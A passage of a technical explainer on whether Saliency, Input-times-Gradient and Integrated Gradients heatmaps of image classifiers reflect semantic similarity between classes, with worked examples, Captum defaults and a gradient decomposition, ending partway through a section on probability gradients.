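# Do Saliency, Integrated Gradients and Input-times-Gradient heatmaps reflect semantic similarity between classes?

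## The question: should similar classes have similar heatmaps?

An image classifier, usually a neural network, takes a picture and returns a score for every class on a fixed list, such as *husky*, *wolf* and *flute*. An attribution method gives each pixel a number for its contribution to one of those scores, and the numbers, shown as colours or brightness, make a heatmap. Most published heatmaps are for the class that the network chose, but the method works for any class on the list, so one photograph of a husky can have separate heatmaps for *husky*, *wolf* and *flute*. The question is whether the husky and wolf heatmaps resemble each other more than the husky and flute heatmaps do, and whether the answer depends on the attribution method.

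Three common methods start from the gradient of the score. Saliency shows the gradient's size, Input-times-Gradient multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, and Integrated Gradients averages it over a series of images between a blank one and the real one.

### From a picture to a heatmap

To the network a picture is a long list of numbers, x, with three numbers for each pixel if the picture is in colour. The network turns x into one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits, z_1 to z_C for C classes, and they can be positive or negative. A last step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

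p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_C))

Suppose a classifier with only three classes gives a photograph of a husky logits of 5 for husky, 3 for wolf and −2 for flute. The probabilities are about 88%, 12% and 0.1%. Flute's probability is almost zero, but its logit still depends on the pixels, so a photograph with no flute in it has a flute heatmap.

Training adjusts the network by comparing its probabilities with a label. The label is usually one-hot, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, is then minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. If a husky photograph gets 10% for husky, the penalty is 2.3 whether the other 90% went to wolf or to flute. *Beyond One-Hot-Encoding* (Perotti, Bertolotto and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a spoon picture, for which *tea-spoon* and *shark* are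 equally wrong answers. So the labels in ordinary training contain no information that huskies are closer to wolves than to flutes. If the heatmaps reflect that similarity anyway, it must come from the pictures.

The gradient measures how a logit responds to the pixels. The target class c is the class being explained, which need not be the correct or the predicted one. The derivative ∂z_c/∂x_i is the rate at which the logit z_c changes when the pixel value x_i changes by a tiny amount and all other pixel values stay fixed. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* presents this as a local approximation in which, near the given picture, z_c is roughly a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, and the gradient is the list of weights. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still describes a saliency map as the gradient of the class score with respect to every input pixel,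 brightest where a small change would most affect the prediction.

Two choices in this recipe affect any comparison between classes. The first is which score to differentiate. In lecture slides for a Harvard course, Protopapas, Glickman and Tanner point out that the original saliency method uses the logit, not the softmax output. This matters because the probability of husky falls whenever the logit of wolf rises, so a heatmap for the probability of husky also contains pixels that matter only for wolf. The second choice is whether to keep the gradient's sign or, as Saliency usually does, show only absolute values.

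For a fixed picture, the network runs forward once and the gradient computation runs backward once per class. With 100 classes, this gives 100 heatmaps of the same photograph that differ only in their target class. Heatmaps of a husky photograph and a wolf photograph would also differ because the animals stand in different places.

### The husky and the flute

The best-known example of nearly identical heatmaps for different classes is a figure in Cynthia Rudin's essay *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. The figure, credited to Chaofan Chen, shows a photograph of a Siberian husky with two nearly identical heatmaps, one offered as evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky and the other as evidence that it is a transverse flute. Rudin, a computer scientist, wants people to build models they can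 understand directly instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An earlier version of the essay, *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* (2018), used a saliency map for the label "cat" instead.

People often cite the figure against saliency maps in general, but Rudin names neither the algorithm nor the network behind it. The heatmaps are labelled only "Explanations Using Attention Maps". She used the figure again in 2021, in the slides *Interpretable Neural Networks for Computer Vision*, under a heading about saliency maps but with the same label. The figure therefore isn't evidence against Saliency, Input-times-Gradient or Integrated Gradients in particular. It also covers only two classes, husky and flute, on a single photograph. Without a third heatmap, say for wolf, nobody can tell whether the method gives every class the same map or just happened to do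 so for these two.

Rudin's complaint about research practice holds whichever method was used. People who propose explanation methods tend to show the heatmap for the correct class only, so a reader who sees only the husky map can't tell that the flute map is identical. She expects such matches to be common because saliency maps tend to highlight edges, and a picture's edges are the same for every class.

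### Changing with the class, and changing with its meaning

The husky and flute example is about class sensitivity, meaning that a heatmap changes when the target class changes. *Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks*, a 2018 method paper, has a more instructive case because some methods pass it. The heatmap for *eggnog* should fall on the contents of the cup, and the heatmap for *coffee mug* should fall on the cup itself. In the paper's results, deconvolution and layer-wise relevance propagation, two older ways of passing a score back through a network, marked the edges of the container for both classes. Grad-CAM, which works from the coarse feature maps of a late layer, marked the contents for *eggnog* and the handle for *coffee mug*.

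Semantic correspondence means that heatmaps differ more when their classes are further apart in meaning. Let H_a and H_b be the heatmaps of classes a and b on one picture, D a measure of how much two heatmaps differ, and d a measure of distance in meaning. Class sensitivity requires only that D(H_a, H_b) be clearly above zero when a and b are different classes, while semantic correspondence requires it to grow with d(a, b). A method that drew a fresh random pattern for each class would be class-sensitive but have no semantic correspondence.

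A comparison across many classes can have four outcomes. The numbers below are invented examples of the distance from the husky heatmap to three other heatmaps for the same photograph.

| Pattern | Wolf | Cat | Flute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same map for every class | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All maps equally different | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Difference grows with distance in meaning | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Different maps, in no order | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

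If every class has the same map, the map may still show which parts of the picture affect the network's output. But it gives no information about the choice between classes, so a caption such as "evidence for husky" is wrong.

If all the maps differed from each other equally, that would solve the husky and flute problem, but wolf would be no closer to husky than flute is. A network whose training penalised all wrong answers alike might produce this pattern, but so would noise. If each map is mostly its own random speckle, every pair differs by about the same amount, so equal distances alone don't establish that the maps carry information about the class.

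Semantic correspondence means that the heatmaps for two classes differ more the further apart the classes are in meaning. Meaning may not be the cause of this pattern, though. Huskies look more like wolves than like flutes, so a network that had learned only appearances could produce the same ordering.

Heatmaps are hardest to interpret when they differ between classes but the differences don't follow semantic similarity. The network may separate the classes by cues unrelated to their place in a taxonomy, the maps may be noisy, or the measure of semantic similarity may be poor. For example, Perotti and colleagues' taxonomy is debatable because it puts *sea* far from *shark* and *dolphin*, while word embeddings, which are lists of numbers learned from how words occur in text, group the three together.

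### The criterion of Perotti and colleagues

Perotti and colleagues turned Rudin's example into a standard. In contrast to what they call the "husky-flute effect", they want the similarity between two heatmaps to be "proportional to the ontological proximity" of their classes. An ontology is a structured description of the classes in a domain and the relations between them. Theirs is a tree in which *maple* and *oak* meet at *trees* and only meet *rocket* much further up. Taken literally, "proportional" means a straight-line relation, but their experiment only tests whether heatmaps differ more between classes from different groups than between classes in the same group, and Saliency failed even this weaker test.

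The criterion is stricter than the example requires. If the problem is that husky and flute share a heatmap, any class-sensitive method solves it, whether or not classes closer in meaning get more similar heatmaps. Perotti and colleagues give no separate argument for this further requirement. Their main subject is a way of training classifiers on semantically augmented labels, which give some weight to classes related to the correct one, and they use the criterion to evaluate the resulting heatmaps.

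There is still a decent argument that similar classes should have similar heatmaps, because related classes share visual evidence. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) extracted the six visual concepts that most supported each of two sled dog breeds, the Alaskan malamute and the Siberian husky, in a ResNet50, a standard image network. The dataset crops used to display these concepts looked very much alike for the two breeds. If a network recognises both breeds by the same sort of features, their heatmaps should highlight much the same areas in a photograph of either dog, while a flute heatmap has no such reason to match them. If a method produced unrelated malamute and husky heatmaps on such a network, that result would need explaining.

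However, because the two sets of heatmaps looked so similar, they did not show why the network chose one breed over the other. Similar heatmaps for similar classes may be accurate and still not explain the choice between those classes, which is what users are most likely to ask about. People rarely need to know why a network chose a dissimilar class, such as a dog over a flute.

### Where the criterion can mislead

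A heatmap is supposed to describe the network, regardless of how the ontology relates the classes. Suppose a network has learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. On a photograph of a husky in snow, an accurate heatmap for "husky" would mostly highlight the dog, and one for "wolf" would mostly highlight the snow. The criterion would count this as a failure because two closely related classes have very different maps, even though these maps would correctly show someone debugging the network that it uses snow to identify wolves.

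Rudin gives an example from criminal justice of an explanation that matches a model's predictions but misdescribes its computation. A rule that predicts re-arrest from race might agree closely with a model that uses only age and criminal history, because race and criminal history are correlated in the data. Similarly, heatmaps that match a taxonomy could look sensible without being faithful to the model.

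There is also no ground truth for settling such cases, as *Saliency Maps* concedes. Molnar shows a bowl of ramen that a network classified as *soup bowl* with 50% probability. One method highlighted the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks, while another highlighted the egg and the upper part of the bowl. The network could have used either set of features. If a set of heatmaps departs from the ontological order, that alone does not show whether the method or the network is responsible.

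Whether similar classes should have similar heatmaps also depends on what is in the photograph. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) searches for the smallest set of pixels that is enough for a network to recognise a given class. One of its examples is a photograph of an ice-cream sundae, in which the network recognises *ice cream* and *chocolate sauce* with comparable confidence. The method selected the white scoop at the bottom of the glass for ice cream and the brown drizzle over the top for chocolate sauce. Both classes are sweet foods, and any sensible taxonomy would put them closer to each other than to a flute, yet good maps for them lie in different places. This is one picture, and an optimised mask is not a gradient heatmap, so the example isn't evidence of how the three gradient methods behave. But it does show that the criterion can't hold for every picture. At best it could hold on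 average, and it is more plausible for photographs of a single object, where husky and wolf, for example, are possible labels for the same animal.

Another difficulty is that a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. This was Rudin's original point, already present in the version with the cat. Two classes can depend on the same region for different features, such as the shape of an ear for one class and the colour of its fur for the other, and their maps will coincide even though the evidence differs.

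Two similar classes can even use the same region in opposite ways. Suppose that, for three pixels, the gradient of the husky logit is (0.8, −0.5, 0.1) and the gradient of the wolf logit is (−0.8, 0.5, 0.1). Brightening the first pixel raises the husky logit and lowers the wolf logit by the same amount. If the method takes absolute values, both maps are (0.8, 0.5, 0.1). If it keeps the signs, the maps are almost exact opposites, with a cosine similarity of about −0.98 on a scale from −1 to 1. If such opposition occurs anywhere, it is most likely between similar classes, because those are the hardest for a network to tell apart. So the same network on the same photograph could satisfy the criterion or violate it badly, depending on whether the method discards the sign.

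These objections count against using the criterion to test whether a heatmap is correct, but they matter much less when comparing methods. If Saliency, Input-times-Gradient and Integrated Gradients explain the same classes on the same photographs with the same network, then what the network has learned about wolves is the same for all three. Any difference in how well their heatmaps follow the ontology has to come from the methods or from how the maps were displayed and measured. That difference still wouldn't show which method is the most faithful.

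## Computing the three heatmaps

All three methods start from the derivatives ∂z_c/∂x_i, but only Saliency discards their sign. Discarding the sign can change whether wolf or flute has the heatmap closer to husky's.

### Saliency

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced Saliency as a way to rank the pixels of a picture by their influence on one class score. In a linear classifier, whose scores are weighted sums of the pixel values, a large weight, positive or negative, marks an important pixel. For a deep network they put the derivatives in place of the weights, so the Saliency score of pixel value i is

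Saliency_i = |∂z_c/∂x_i|

After the backward pass produces the gradient, the only remaining step is to take absolute values. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with high scores to lie on the object. They averaged their published maps over ten cropped and mirrored versions of each picture, a smoothing step that the formula doesn't include.

Their figures show the map for the top class only. They also entered the method in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, where they turned the maps for the network's five top classes into boxes around objects. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, though only the winner had trained on annotated object locations. This is decent evidence that Saliency finds objects, but it doesn't show how much the five maps of one picture differed.

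### Input-times-Gradient

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, were mainly proposing another method, DeepLIFT, and Input-times-Gradient was one of the simpler methods they compared it with. Its formula is

Input-times-Gradient_i = x_i · ∂z_c/∂x_i

The product estimates how much the logit would fall if the pixel value were set to zero, assuming the gradient stays constant over that change. A positive score means the pixel value supports the class, and a negative score means it counts against it. The multiplication adds almost no computation, so a single backward pass is enough for both a Saliency map and an Input-times-Gradient map.

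Shrikumar and colleagues considered the resulting maps much better than plain gradients. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, were more cautious, because some of the extra sharpness may come from the photograph, which is now multiplied into the map. They gave a better reason for multiplying. Suppose an investor's capital in ten years will be 1.05·x_1 + 10·x_2, where x_1 and x_2 are the amounts in two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go into x_2. But if x_1 is $100,000 and x_2 is $1,000, the products are $105,000 and $10,000, and most of the final capital comes from x_1.

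Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and the product of the gradient and the input a global one. In a photograph, local attribution concerns which pixels would change the husky score if altered slightly, while global attribution concerns how much each pixel contributes to the current score. Saliency and Input-times-Gradient can therefore rank the same pixels differently without either being wrong.

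### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, replaced the gradient at the picture with an average of gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline x′, such as a black image, and runs straight to the picture x:

Integrated Gradients_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂z_c(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

α measures how far along the path an image lies. With a black baseline, α = 0 gives a black image, α = 0.5 gives the photograph at half brightness, and α = 1 gives the photograph itself.

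A computer approximates the integral with a sum. It makes m evenly spaced images along the path, computes the gradient of the target logit at each, averages the m gradients, and multiplies the average by the difference between the picture and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the result within 5% of the exact value, though they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

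Integrated Gradients needs more computation than the other two methods because of its steps. According to the *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* in the documentation for Captum, a PyTorch library of attribution methods, Saliency and Input-times-Gradient process each example once, while Integrated Gradients processes it once per step. For one photograph and 100 target classes, Saliency and Input-times-Gradient together need 100 backward passes, and Integrated Gradients with 50 steps needs 5,000.

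Sundararajan and colleagues also compared Integrated Gradients with Input-times-Gradient on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and judged by eye that Integrated Gradients better reflected the distinctive features of each picture. They made maps only for the highest-scoring class.

### Saturation

The reason for averaging is that a score can rise with the evidence and then level off. On the level stretch the gradient is zero, even if the evidence was what raised the score in the first place. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this saturation with a function of one input:

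f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The ReLU, the most common non-linear element in image networks, returns its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. So f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. With an input of 2 and a baseline of 0, the output increases from 0 to 1, and all of that increase must be due to x, the only input. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so Saliency is 0 and Input-times-Gradient is 2 × 0 = 0. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, which averages 0.5, so Integrated Gradients is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Christopher Potts has a notebook with this function as a small PyTorch model, which readers can use to run Captum's methods.

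Saturation could distort a comparison between classes. Suppose the husky and wolf logits both depend on a fur detector, and a photograph has so much fur that the detector's output has levelled off. Its gradient is then zero for both classes, so the fur is missing from both Saliency maps, and the maps differ only in evidence that has not levelled off. If that remaining evidence is what separates the two classes, the maps will look less alike than the evidence the network actually uses for each class.

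### Completeness

Integrated Gradients has a property called completeness, which means that the scores add up to the change in the output between baseline and picture:

sum of all Integrated Gradients_i = z_c(x) − z_c(x′)

Completeness is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied to a path. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), it gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. A pixel with a score of 0.3 accounts for 0.3 units of the logit's total change. Saliency scores have no such unit and don't add up to any particular quantity.

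Completeness limits how similar two classes' maps can be. Suppose the earlier husky photograph has logits of 5, 3 and −2 for husky, wolf and flute, and all three logits are 0 at the baseline. The scores in each map must then sum to 5, 3 and −2 respectively, so the husky and flute maps can't be identical. Rescaling each map to the same range before comparing them removes this guarantee. Completeness also gives no reason to expect the husky and wolf maps to have high scores in the same places.

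Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x_1, x_2) with x_1 = 1, x_2 = 3 and a baseline of zero, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole increase to x_1, because x_1 is the smaller value along the path. The Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could change one at a time, assigns half to each. Both results satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is somewhat subjective.

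The scores within a region also don't have to add up to the change in output when that region is removed. Ancona and colleagues define a stricter property, Sensitivity-n, which requires the scores of any n features to add up to the change in output from removing them. Completeness is the case where n is the total number of features. They prove that none of the methods they analyse, including Input-times-Gradient and Integrated Gradients, can satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n unless the model behaves linearly. One number per pixel can't express how pixels interact. If the pixels of a husky's ears have a total score of 2, painting over the ears may lower the logit by 1 or by 4.

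Sundararajan and colleagues support their choice of a straight path with further axioms. Symmetry preservation requires two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values to get equal scores, and they prove that the straight path is the only single path that always satisfies it. Later papers proved uniqueness in other ways, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes the allowed kind of attribution and path in advance. A method can satisfy all of these axioms without giving related classes similar heatmaps.

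### When two of the methods give the same map

In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so averaging it along a path changes nothing. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients then equals Input-times-Gradient. Ancona and colleagues prove this for linear models and for networks that behave linearly on a given task. In their tests, a shallow network that classified film reviews as positive or negative behaved almost linearly, and the methods' results agreed.

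Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, proved a result that covers many more image networks. Most layers of a network multiply their inputs by weights and add a constant, the bias. Without biases, a ReLU network has a convenient property: doubling every pixel value doubles every logit. In general, for any positive number α,

z_c(αx) = α·z_c(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to x_i shows that the gradient at αx equals the gradient at x. The path from a zero baseline to the picture consists of these points αx, so the average gradient along it equals the gradient at the picture. Integrated Gradients and Input-times-Gradient therefore produce the same map, so Input-times-Gradient is also complete.

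The example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) doesn't have this property because both of its 1s are biases. Ordinary image networks usually have biases too, so Integrated Gradients and Input-times-Gradient generally differ, by an amount that depends on the network. Hesse and colleagues removed the biases from standard networks and report a surprisingly small effect on accuracy. On a network like that, a study that computed both methods for the logit with a zero baseline would get the same heatmap twice. This doesn't hold for probabilities, because doubling the pixel values doesn't double the output of a softmax.

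Saliency never joins this agreement, even in a linear model, because it discards the sign and leaves out the input.

### Husky, wolf and flute in a linear model

A small invented example shows how much the sign can matter. Suppose that a linear classifier without biases looks at a picture of four pixels with the values x = (1, 2, 3, 1). Its weights are

- husky: (2, 1, 0, −1)
- wolf: (2, 0.5, 0, −1)
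- flute: (−2, −1, 0, 1)

The husky and wolf logits depend on nearly the same evidence in the same direction, while the flute logit depends on the same pixels in the opposite direction. The logits are 3 for husky, 2 for wolf and −3 for flute. The table shows the maps and their mean absolute differences, meaning the distance between two maps' scores at each pixel, averaged over the four pixels.

| Map | Husky | Wolf | Flute | Husky to wolf | Husky to flute |
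|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | (2, 1, 0, 1) | (2, 0.5, 0, 1) | (2, 1, 0, 1) | 0.125 | 0 |
| Signed gradient | (2, 1, 0, −1) | (2, 0.5, 0, −1) | (−2, −1, 0, 1) | 0.125 | 2 |
| Input-times-Gradient | (2, 2, 0, −1) | (2, 1, 0, −1) | (−2, −2, 0, 1) | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Absolute Input-times-Gradient | (2, 2, 0, 1) | (2, 1, 0, 1) | (2, 2, 0, 1) | 0.25 | 0 |

Saliency gives husky and flute identical maps, so husky's map is closer to flute's than to wolf's. With Input-times-Gradient, flute's map is ten times as far from husky's as wolf's is. Because the model is linear, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same figures as Input-times-Gradient.

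The other two rows of the table show that the sign makes the difference, so Input-times-Gradient is not necessarily the better method. The signed gradient already puts flute far away without multiplication by the input, and flute is again identical to husky when one takes absolute values of Input-times-Gradient.

The effect is as large as possible here because flute's weights are the exact negative of husky's. In a real network, the flute logit would also depend on features of its own. Dropping the sign can also help semantic correspondence, as it did earlier when husky and wolf responded to the same pixels in opposite ways. Experiments would be needed to find out which effect is larger in a trained network.

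### Absolute values by default in Captum

By default (`abs=True`), Captum's Saliency returns the absolute value of each gradient. With `abs=False`, it returns the signed gradient. Captum's Input-times-Gradient returns the signed product and has no such setting. Captum's documentation for Integrated Gradients doesn't list one either.

| Captum default | Saliency | Input-times-Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
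|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | absolute value | signed | signed |
| Multiplied by | nothing | input | input minus baseline |
| Baseline | none | none | zero |
| Steps | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Colour channels | separate | separate | separate |

With these defaults, the Saliency maps are unsigned, while the Integrated Gradients and Input-times-Gradient maps are signed. If Saliency does worse at separating husky from flute, the missing signs may be the reason, rather than the gradient itself. A fairer comparison would compute signed and absolute versions of all three, which needs no further backward passes. Captum's Integrated Gradients can also leave out the multiplication by the input (`multiply_by_inputs=False`), which helps separate the effect of that multiplication from the effect of averaging the gradients.

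Keeping the sign isn't always an improvement. Ancona and colleagues left Saliency out of their comparison because absolute values don't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. But on Inception V3, a large image classifier, they found that all the gradient-based methods they tested predicted the sign poorly and produced noisy maps. If many of the signs are wrong, signed maps of husky and wolf may differ mostly by chance.

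Software can also remove the sign later, when it draws the map. Captum's plotting code can keep only positive scores, only negative scores or absolute values, and it then trims outliers and rescales the rest. A similar plotting function from Seldon, a software company, uses absolute values by default. Shrikumar and colleagues showed only the positive part of Input-times-Gradient in their image comparison. A published heatmap may therefore look unsigned even though the method produces signed scores, and distances computed from the image would differ from distances computed from the scores.

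### Colour channels

For a colour photograph, each method produces three scores per pixel, one for each colour channel, but a heatmap usually shows only one. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value of the three, as does Xplique, another library of attribution methods. Shrikumar and colleagues added the three scores. Captum returns all three, so the user can choose how to combine them.

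Suppose a pixel's red, green and blue scores are (0.6, −0.5, −0.1) for husky and (0.6, 0.5, 0.1) for flute. Taking the largest absolute value gives 0.6 for both classes, so the pixel looks the same in both heatmaps. Summing the scores gives 0 for husky and 1.2 for flute. Only the sum preserves completeness, but it lets opposite scores cancel, so a pixel with strong effects in two channels can look irrelevant. A comparison of the three methods has to merge the channels the same way for each, or skip merging and measure distances on all the scores.

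### Baseline and number of steps

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives a network score close to zero. For images, they use black and note that random noise would also qualify, though black may give cleaner edges. *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* mentions black images, white images and the average of the two as common choices.

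Captum uses a baseline of zeros if the user supplies none, but zero isn't always black. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the average training image from the pictures they trained their network on, so an input of zeros represented the average image. Shrikumar and colleagues likewise used zeros after preprocessing. The scale also affects Input-times-Gradient. A black pixel always scores 0 if black is represented by zero, but it can score high if preprocessing gives black a negative value.

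Comparing classes with Integrated Gradients requires checking the baseline's score for every class. Sundararajan and colleagues had outputs between 0 and 1 in mind, and for a network with many classes it isn't hard to find an image with a probability near zero for most of them. But the logits for that same image can be far from zero and can differ between classes such as husky and flute. Each class's map then explains the change in its logit from the baseline value, not the whole logit.

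Captum approximates the integral in Integrated Gradients with 50 steps by default, spaced by the Gauss-Legendre rule, which is more accurate than equal intervals. A library from the OpenXAI Project uses 20 steps. With equal intervals, increasing the number of steps from 5 to 51 changes the result for the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from 0.8 to 0.98, closer to the exact answer of 1.

Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in the output. If they don't, Sundararajan and colleagues advise taking more steps. Captum returns the discrepancy only if the user requests it. A class comparison needs this check for every target class, since one logit may be much less linear along the path than another. An error of 5% is harmless in a single heatmap, but it could be a large part of the difference between a husky map and a wolf map. The check does not show whether the maps stay stable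 under a different baseline or step count.

### Logit or probability

All three methods can be applied to either the logit or the probability. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the logit because an image could reach a high probability by lowering the scores of the other classes instead of showing the class in question. They gave this reason when describing a related technique, which generates an image with a high score for a class, and found the results less clear when they tried the probability. Shrikumar and colleagues also used the score before the last non-linear step, and the documentation of Xplique's *gradient input* recommends the layer before the softmax.

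Sundararajan and colleagues, by contrast, define Integrated Gradients for an output between 0 and 1. The formula is the same, but by completeness the scores then add up to a change in output that can't exceed 1. Shrikumar and colleagues show that this can shrink the scores of redundant evidence. In their example, a sigmoid squeezes the sum x_1 + x_2 into the range from 0 to 1, giving 0.5 when both inputs are 0. If x_1 is 100 and x_2 is 0, x_1 gets a score of 0.5. If both are 100, each gets only 0.25, although x_1 hasn't changed. If the target were the sum itself, x_1 would get 100 in both cases. They calculated this for DeepLIFT, but Integrated Gradients gives the same numbers. In a photograph with plenty of evidence for husky, each piece of evidence would get a low score if the target were the probability.

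Captum differentiates whatever the user's model returns, so it has no default choice between logits and probabilities. The example classifier in its documentation for all three methods returns class probabilities. Someone who follows that example with a model that ends in a softmax gets heatmaps for probabilities, which also reflect pixels that affect the other classes' logits.

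## Why heatmaps for different classes resemble each other

The husky, wolf and flute maps of a photograph come from one network and share almost all of its computation, because the classes separate only in the last layer. Splitting the gradient at that layer shows why the maps tend to look alike and how similarity in meaning between the classes could affect them.

### Class weights and shared features

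Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, describe a classifier as two stages. All layers except the last turn the picture x into a list of numbers h(x), the features. The last layer computes every logit as a weighted sum of those features plus a constant:

z_c = w_c · h(x) + b_c

Only the weight vector w_c and the constant b_c belong to class c. Every class uses the same features.

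To get from a logit back to the pixels, one also needs the derivative of each feature with respect to each pixel value. These derivatives form a table J, the Jacobian, with one row per feature and one column per pixel value. By the chain rule, the gradient of the logit for class c is

g_c = Jᵀ w_c

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. J changes from photograph to photograph but not from class to class, so 100 gradients of one photograph are 100 weightings of the same table. The similarity of two gradients depends on their inner product:

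g_a · g_b = w_aᵀ J Jᵀ w_b

Dividing the dot product of g_a and g_b by the product of their lengths gives the cosine. The formula doesn't include the class taxonomy, so the husky gradient can be closer to the wolf gradient than to the flute gradient only if the husky and wolf weights are more alike than the husky and flute weights, or if the pixels of this photograph mostly affect features that have similar weights for husky and wolf.

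How similar two classes' gradients are can depend on the photograph. Consider an invented network with two features, fur and facial markings, whose weights are (1, 1) for husky, (1, −1) for wolf and (−1, 0) for flute. Fur raises the scores of both animals, while markings raise the husky score and lower the wolf score. Each photograph has two pixels, one affecting fur and the other affecting markings. In photograph A, fur responds three times as strongly to its pixel as markings do to theirs, so the gradients for husky, wolf and flute are (3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, 0). In photograph B, the fur feature has nearly levelled off and markings respond three times as strongly as fur, so the gradients are (1, 3), (1, −3) and (−1, 0).

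| Cosine | Husky and wolf | Husky and flute |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | 0 | −0.71 |
| Gradients, photograph A | 0.8 | −0.95 |
| Gradients, photograph B | −0.8 | −0.32 |

In photograph B, the flute heatmap is closer to the husky heatmap than the wolf heatmap is, although the weights are the same. Comparing classes therefore requires many photographs.

Maps for unrelated classes also have large values in the same places because they share J. The gradient at a single pixel value is the inner product of w_c with one column of J. If changing that pixel value barely affects any feature, the column is close to zero, and so is the gradient for every class. A pixel on a sharp edge may affect many features, so its gradient is likely to be large for most classes, though the sign can differ. This fits Rudin's expectation that heatmaps highlight edges whatever the class. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi,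 Fong and colleagues, 2020) likewise found that a network's features are less class-specific in layers closer to the input, and any pixel heatmap has to be computed through those layers.

### The shared component

The gradients of different classes can also share a component s, so that g_c = s + u_c, where u_c is the remainder for class c. Ordinary training doesn't penalise a large s, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The earlier husky photograph had logits of 5, 3 and −2. Adding 100 to each would leave the probabilities at about 88%, 12% and 0.1%.

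Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that adding the same function of the image, q(x), to every logit leaves all probabilities and the training loss unchanged for every image. But it changes every logit gradient by the gradient of q, so two networks can make identical predictions and have completely different heatmaps. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that a logit gradient is meaningless on its own and advise against using logit gradients for interpretation if possible.

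A shared component makes the gradients of all classes look similar without necessarily changing which pairs are most similar. Suppose the class parts u_a and u_b have length 1 and are at right angles to the shared part s, which has length 3. The inner product of the two gradients is 9 + u_a · u_b, and each gradient has a squared length of 10. The cosine is therefore 1.0 if the class parts are identical, 0.9 if they are at right angles to each other and 0.8 if they are opposites.

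| Length of shared part | Identical class parts | Unrelated | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

With a shared part of length 3, even classes that are otherwise exact opposites have a cosine of 0.8, and a viewer would probably call their heatmaps the same. The cosines still rank pairs of classes in the same order, but they all lie between 0.8 and 1, where a little noise can change that order.

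*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the extreme case. It describes an alteration to VGG19, a standard image network, that leaves the probabilities unchanged. After the alteration, heatmaps computed from the logits highlighted the upper left corner of the picture for every class, while heatmaps computed from the probabilities didn't change. The alteration was deliberate, and the heatmaps came from the last convolutional layer rather than from pixel gradients, so the demonstration doesn't show how large the shared component is in an ordinary network.

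There is reason to expect the shared part to be small, at least in the last layer. For one training picture, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to w_c is (p_c − y_c) h(x), where y_c is the label for class c. The probabilities add up to 1 and so do the labels, so these derivatives add up to zero over the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average of the weight vectors at its random starting value, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks it. With 100 independent random vectors, the average starts at about a tenth of the length of a single one, which is far from the factor of 3 in the example. This guarantee does not hold for optimisers that rescale each weight's update separately, such as Adam. J can also turn a small average in the weights into a larger shared part of the gradients.

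Heatmaps for different classes may also resemble each other because their gradients partly reflect what photographs in general look like. Srinivas and Fleuret explain why gradients look meaningful by treating each logit as an implicit model of pictures of its class. On this view, the husky gradient indicates which changes would make the photograph more typical of husky pictures. Some of those changes would presumably make it more typical of photographs in general, and the flute gradient would contain them too. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, Srinivas and Fleuret found that training the implicit model to fit real pictures better made the gradients better at identifying unimportant pixels. They didn't compare the maps of different classes, so using their explanation to account for similar maps is only a plausible extension of it.

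### Using probabilities instead of logits

The shared component cancels if one differentiates the probability. The gradient of p_c is

∇p_c = p_c (g_c − Σ_k p_k g_k)

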